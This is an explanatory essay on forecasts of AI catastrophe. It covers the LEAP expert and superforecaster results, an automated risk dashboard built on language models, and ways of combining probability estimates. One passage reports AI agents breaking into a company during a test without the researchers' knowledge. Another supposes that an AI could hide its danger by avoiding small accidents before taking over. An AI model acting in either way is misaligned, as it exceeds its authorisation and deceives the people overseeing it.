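In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2060, 14 years later than the median expert. That difference has gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system had to meet three conditions:

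- People could buy access to it.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it could outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it would cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human work.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

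These years assume that it happens this century, and the experts' median forecast leaves a 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone with the experts' median views would reach a 50% chance overall when the conditional chance was 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That would be around 2057, because the experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Panelists answering the question also have to predict what the panel will say. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2050 if she thinks her colleagues will take ten years to acknowledge it. People also had to predict the panel's judgment in an earlier LEAP question about scenarios for AI progress, and the Institute revised its report on that question after readers criticised how it had presented the results.

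The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on a more concrete question. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI models can complete by how long each would take a skilled person. LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

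Both groups may still have underestimated near-term AI progress. They expected the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The most reliable evidence of changed minds comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, so any shift can't be due to the Institute recruiting different people. The question asked how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, with the superforecasters moving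 about twice as far as the experts. Most individuals didn't change their forecasts much, and 11% lowered them by more than a point.

### When timing stops being the explanation

Superforecasters came to expect powerful AI as soon as the experts did, but their risk estimate for 2100 rose only from 2.13% to 2.4%. This suggests that expecting powerful AI later wasn't the only reason they had been less worried. Most of the narrowing came from experts lowering their estimates.

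The superforecasters' earlier answers make it more surprising that their estimate of catastrophe rose by only an eighth. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. By 2026, they gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, with a median year of 2047, which together imply at least a 40% chance by 2047. Someone who still put extinction at 1% given AGI by 2070 would have to put it at 0.4% or more overall, nearly double the earlier 0.225%.

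Part of the answer may be that the two surveys defined AGI differently. The 2022 definition was cheap AI that could replace all human labour, or that changed the world about as much, whereas LEAP's doesn't require any physical work. The superforecasters may also consider advanced AI less dangerous than they once did, perhaps because today's models mostly do what people ask. The medians can't distinguish between these explanations.

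LEAP also tested timing by asking panelists to assume how fast AI would improve. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The medians for experts were:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
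| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts think the pace of AI matters a lot, but pace doesn't seem to explain all of their disagreement with the superforecasters. Insider.gr reports that both groups roughly doubled their overall estimates when they assumed rapid progress, which leaves the experts' estimate about twice the superforecasters', at 10% against roughly 5% by 2100. If the two groups disagreed only about pace, that assumption should have removed the gap. The comparison is approximate because neither article gives the superforecasters' exact figure.

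Timing could still explain more than this suggests. Two groups can have the same median year for AGI but disagree about the chance that it comes very soon, and an AI that arrives in 2029 may be much more dangerous than one in 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039, assuming it comes this century. Comparing that estimate with the superforecasters' would be more useful than comparing the medians.

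The superforecasters and experts both expect AI to have large effects, but the superforecasters are more hopeful about what those effects will be. On Silver's scale, the superforecasters gave AI a 34% chance of being an 8, a 23% chance of being a 9 and an 8.5% chance of being a 10, while the experts gave 35%, 24% and 11%. However, 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

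### Small disasters and large ones

LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of this at 70%, higher than the median expert's 62%. The public put it at 35%. Both groups of forecasters thought that, if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance it comes by 2035. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes, followed by military systems.

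Any catastrophe that killed 800 million people would also pass the lower threshold, so the two estimates can be compared as a ratio. The experts gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and a 62% chance of passing the lower threshold, a ratio of about 1 to 31. The superforecasters gave 0.88% and 70%, a ratio of about 1 to 80. These ratios combine medians from different questions, but they match the Good Judgment project, where superforecasters accepted the possibility of serious damage from AI more readily than that of damage that kept growing.

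In their written explanations, worried and unworried panelists agreed that faster AI progress is riskier because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters seem to agree on how likely governments are to act. Both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but that didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The groups more likely disagree about whether such restrictions would come early enough, or would work.

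### After the summer of 2026

LEAP collected these forecasts before some alarming news about AI came out. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In September, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they couldn't control. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

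Hubinger's estimate is five times the median LEAP expert's for 2050, although it covers a shorter period and a far worse event. That doesn't mean the break-in made AI experts more worried, because Hubinger works on making AI systems safe, and people in such jobs gave high estimates long before 2026. He also didn't say he had raised his. Murphy and colleagues had already found in 2025 that most of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

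Forecasters have publicly changed their minds about AI, though not necessarily about its dangers. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville withdrew his claim from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He had thought the models lacked insight, but changed his mind partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the subject. His post is about how well AI can forecast and gives no new estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that people will keep AI under control.

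If a later LEAP wave repeated the catastrophe question, the Institute could compare each panelist's answer with the one they gave in May or June to see whether the summer's events had changed it.

### AI systems that forecast AI disasters

On 11 September 2026, the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which tracks the risk using forecasts from several leading language models. A public dashboard displays their combined estimates of the chance of various disasters. The models can repeat a forecast whenever there is news, while a survey of hundreds of people takes weeks.

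The economist Tim Harford described the results in the *Financial Times* later that month. The models gave less than a 0.5% chance that AI would kill around a tenth of humanity by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. These upper limits are too high to show whether the models' forecasts are closer to those of the experts or the superforecasters. The models also gave an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. The superforecasters gave 9.05% in 2022 for the whole period to 2100, so the models' forecasts appear to be more pessimistic than theirs, at least for the next few decades.

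How far we can trust these estimates depends partly on how well AI forecasts other things. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier they had won by about 20. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding more systems to an average can make it less accurate. AIRO's accuracy will depend on which models the Institute includes.

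Another problem is that AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) that year. Scott Alexander asked the Institute's staff whether telling a model to assume very fast AI progress would correct for this. They said the model just raises its estimates for everything to do with AI, without working out what such progress would lead to.

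AIRO's models have also learned from human-written text, very likely including the tournament's results and years of argument about them. If their estimate is 2% by 2050, it might be independent or might just repeat the experts' 2%.

In the more original part of the project, the models also forecast smaller losses, starting at about a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Some of these forecasts will be settled within a few years, so the Institute can check how accurate the models' probabilities were. Harford suggests that we might also learn something about larger losses from these smaller ones.

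In principle one could extend the pattern from small losses to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. But the answer is very sensitive to how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the world should expect one AI accident that kills at least 50 people by 2050. A catastrophe that kills 800 million is 16 million times larger, or about 7.2 steps of a factor of ten. If each step makes accidents half as common, the expected number of catastrophes is:

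1 ÷ 2^7.2 ≈ 0.0068

That is a chance of about 0.7%. If each step makes them a third as common, the chance is about 0.04%. No one could work out from a few years of small accidents which of these is right for disasters far larger than any on record.

The two sides would also draw different lessons from the same accidents. Skeptics like James would expect each accident to prompt better safeguards, while someone from the concerned group could answer that an AI capable of taking over would have good reason to avoid causing small accidents first.

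## What people conclude from the gap, and how the estimates can be combined

Someone who needs one number for the risk of human extinction from AI can use the superforecasters' estimate, the experts' estimate, or an average of the two. They can also decide that neither number should influence policy.

### Siding with the superforecasters

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who has written a book about prediction, thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction". But The Irish Times also reports that she thinks forecasts of AI disaster vary widely "because we are clueless", so her support for their 0.38% estimate is weak.

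A common argument for the lower estimate is that people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so these specialists will report a lot of fear in surveys whether or not it is justified. A contributor to the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued from track records instead. Tetlock's research had found that domain experts forecast poorly and superforecasters forecast much better, so the contributor thought everyone should revise their view of the risk.

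Self-selection could make the experts' 3% too high, but that doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three of them had turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crosswords or read. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to spend 50 hours reducing the risk instead of forecasting it. If so, including the people who stayed away would have widened the gap. Karger doubted that self-selection had affected the experts' numbers much, because they were close to earlier estimates.

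Another contributor to the discussion of Tetlock's results replied with the example of Samotsvety, whose members also forecast well but were far more worried.

### Siding with the experts

Karger also gave an argument for trusting the experts, without endorsing it. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, a record of accurate forecasts from periods of slower change may be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast AI.

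The short-run results give this some support, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated AI progress. Scott Alexander noticed a similar pattern on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. Participants in the tournament had predicted when an AI would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to them. The superforecasters said 2060 and the experts said 2045, but Alexander judged that GPT-4 was already very close.

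Someone can reject the superforecasters' number without accepting the experts'. Alexander thought even the experts' 3% was far too low. In the dialogue *Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable*, one side finds the superforecasters' figures "unseriously low" and suspects that the forecasters weren't really answering the question. The other side would "defer quite a lot" to the superforecasters. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

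It's also unclear which experts to trust. The commentator Richard Hanania argued that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field can't agree on anything. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 25, about three times the ratio between the tournament's two medians.

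Extinction also depends on how companies and governments behave, and an AI researcher may know no more about that than anyone else.

### Giving weight to both

Karger mentioned giving each group's estimate some weight, but he objected that this implies the truth lies between the two. Both estimates could be far too high if people can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 2%, which is between the two groups' estimates, but it was one in 30 million among people who had seen the odds of some known unlikely events.

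The blogger Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, averages anyway. He worked through a list of reasons why humanity might survive, gave each a probability, and arrived at a 42.22% chance of doom. He then gave 40% of the weight to that number and 60% to the superforecasters' 2026 median for an AI catastrophe by 2050, which was 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins trusts the superforecasters' ability to predict the future more than his own. But he doesn't defer to them completely, because their records come from near-term, repeatable questions and they underestimated AI progress. A year earlier he had given them 80% of the weight, which would have made the combined estimate 9.15%.

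He admits that the 60% is "largely arbitrary" and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%, so the two decimal places in his headline figure mean very little. He also averaged estimates of different events, because the superforecasters' number was for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Robins helpfully publishes his own estimate as well as the adjusted one. If everyone adjusted their estimates towards everyone else's and published only the results, anyone averaging those results would count the same opinions several times. Alexander noticed this problem in 2023 and suggested that people could act on the adjusted number and keep their original estimate for others to use. He lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which gave the tournament roughly a third of the weight.

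### Two ways to average

The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the equal-weight version of the logarithmic average Robins mentioned. The Institute used the same calculation to find compromise probabilities in the 2023 collaboration. Here the two estimates correspond to odds of 0.003815 and 0.03093, so the result is:

√(0.003815 × 0.03093) = 0.01086, which is a probability of 1.07%

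The table applies both methods to the tournament's medians, the final medians from the 2023 collaboration, and the estimates of two participants in that collaboration, Claire and Riley, which were especially far apart.

| Estimates | Higher ÷ lower | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic ÷ geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 7.9 | 1.69% | 1.07% | 1.6 |
| 0.12% and 20% | 167 | 10.06% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
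| One in a billion and 30% | 300 million | 15% | 0.002% | about 7,200 |

The choice of method matters more as the estimates move apart. Suppose the lower estimate is a and the higher one is r times as large. The arithmetic mean is a(1 + r)/2. When both probabilities are small, the geometric mean of the odds is about a√r. Dividing one by the other gives:

(1 + r) ÷ (2√r)

This equals 1 when the estimates are the same and about 1.6 when r is 7.9. For large r, it is roughly half the square root of r. The arithmetic mean is always at least half the higher estimate, so if Claire had said one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, it would still be 15%, while the geometric mean would fall by a factor of about 32.

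The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the right probability but has no idea which. A 50% chance that the experts' 3% estimate is right adds 1.5 percentage points to the mean, however low the other group's estimate is.

The geometric mean makes more sense for someone who thinks both groups misjudged the same evidence by some factor, and that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, a single extreme answer can change the result enormously. If one forecaster gives 0%, the geometric mean is 0% regardless of the other estimates.

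Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people average before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe as it is otherwise. Both groups should then multiply their odds by ten. If they start at 0.12% and 20%, the geometric mean of their odds gives an updated estimate of 14.8% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 53% if they average first and 36% if they update first.

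That inconsistency disappears if, after the event, one also gives more weight to the group that had thought the event more likely. But this requires knowing each group's probability for the event as well as its estimate of the risk.

Neither average would be right if the groups had separate evidence. Two detectives who followed different clues and each came to doubt a suspect's guilt should doubt it more after comparing notes. If both groups had started from even odds and seen entirely different evidence, the right method would be to multiply their odds, which gives about 0.012%, far below either group's estimate. But the tournament's participants had the same background material and argued with one another for months, so multiplying would count a lot of evidence twice.

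Weighting the two groups equally is also a choice. Giving each of the 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts the same weight would lower the arithmetic mean from 1.69% to about 1.03%. All of these averages of the tournament's medians are between 1% and 2%. For the 2023 groups, the result depends so heavily on the method that calling it a consensus would be misleading.

### Doing without a single probability

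Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. Harford wondered whether people exchange P(doom) estimates to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He gave the example of a large maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even an exactly right forecast might not have helped much, because the company needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government that knew the exact risk from AI still wouldn't know which safeguards to build.

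Véliz thinks that giving these forecasts so much attention is itself dangerous, because frightened people may hand over power to anyone who promises safety.

A government has to decide whether to allow or delay a new AI system, even if it refuses to put a number on the risk of extinction. If it allows a system that it would have stopped at a 10% risk, it is acting as though the risk is below 10%. This assumption is harder to criticise when the government doesn't state a number.

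Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping the probability but adding measures that separate chance from ignorance. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He asks the reader to imagine having seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and to say how likely a star is on the next roll.

- You know that one side of the six has a star, so the evidence for a star has a strength of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
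- You know that two sides are blank, so as many as four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are like those, the probability is 1/3.

The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, measures how much you don't know about the die. If you saw every side, all three numbers would be the same, though the roll would still be random.

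Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). He then shows how the two groups in the 2023 collaboration could have reached their starting estimates of 0.1% and 25% with equally strong evidence for a catastrophe:

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
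|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

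One problem with the extra numbers is that the probability formula assumes the unknown part of the question resembles the known part. In the concerned group's row, the 25% would come from the 0.2% of the question that the group claimed to know anything about.

The result also depends on how one combines people's answers. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each expert instead assigns the rest to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while Yager's rule, which treats the experts' contradictions as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

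Lohn acknowledges that such rules can give strange answers. For example, one doctor might be 99% sure a patient has meningitis and 1% sure it is a brain tumour, while another is 99% sure it is concussion and 1% sure it is a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards every combination in which their diagnoses conflict. Only the tumour remains, so the rule assigns it 100% certainty.

He also concedes that people have had more practice with probabilities, and that nobody can test which measures are more accurate for AI catastrophes. He mainly argues that Belief and Plausibility communicate uncertainty better. A minister who hears that a catastrophe has a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85% learns something useful, that experts know very little, but she still has to decide what to do.

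### When the gap would change a decision

With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means 240 million. These are averages over possible futures, and in most of those futures AI doesn't cause extinction. Both numbers are enormous, which helps explain why several skeptics in the 2023 collaboration regarded even a 1% risk as far too high to accept.

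A commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, making the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. In the tournament, both groups also wanted to put more resources into AI risk. Karger suggested that they might agree on policies too, such as making AI companies legally liable for harm, even if they never agree on the probability.

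The gap matters more for measures with serious downsides. Suppose delaying advanced AI would remove a tenth of the extinction risk, but some people would die because new medicines came later. The delay would save about three million expected lives on the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million on the experts'. In the table, the break-even risk is the chance of extinction at which the lives saved equal the lives lost.

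| Lives lost to the delay | Break-even risk | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.125% | Delay | Delay |
| 10 million | 1.25% | Don't delay | Delay |
| 50 million | 6.25% | Don't delay | Don't delay |

The two groups' estimates lead to different decisions only in the middle row. In that row, the choice of average also changes the decision, because the delay is justified at the arithmetic mean of 1.69% but not at the geometric mean of 1.07%.

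These numbers are invented, and they include only people alive today. Someone who also cares about the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct might accept even the most harmful delay at an extinction risk of 0.38%. A person might also reject even the least harmful delay at a risk of 3%, if they think it would let a more careless developer take the lead.

The same commenter on Hanania's article also pointed out that in many of the futures where humanity survives, AI never becomes much smarter than people. It doesn't cure many diseases in those futures, so few people would die because of a delay. It may therefore be fairer to weigh the lost medicines against the risk of extinction if powerful AI does arrive. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put that risk at 1% and the experts at 6%. If a delay would lead to 10 million deaths in such a world, it would save eight million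 lives on the superforecasters' estimate, which is nearly enough to justify it.

Karger advises running a calculation with both groups' numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. The researcher Matt Clancy did this in a report on whether scientific research does more good than harm, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. In such cases, Karger would be less confident in the conclusion rather than choose one group to believe.

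### Forecasts that already assume precautions

A low forecast isn't necessarily a reason to do less about AI. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to regulate.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of extinction is 3% without strong precautions and 0.1% with them, and sees a 90% chance that people will take them. Her overall forecast is:

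0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.39%

That is almost exactly the superforecasters' number. If a government concluded from it that AI was fairly safe and dropped the precautions, the risk would, in her view, rise to 3%. James, the skeptic who described a "warning paradox", reasoned similarly.

A high forecast can also take precautions into account, if the forecaster expects them to fail. To decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, a government needs to know how much higher the risk would be without it (2.9 percentage points in this example). The 0.38% and the 3% are overall forecasts, so we can't tell from them how large either group thinks that difference is.
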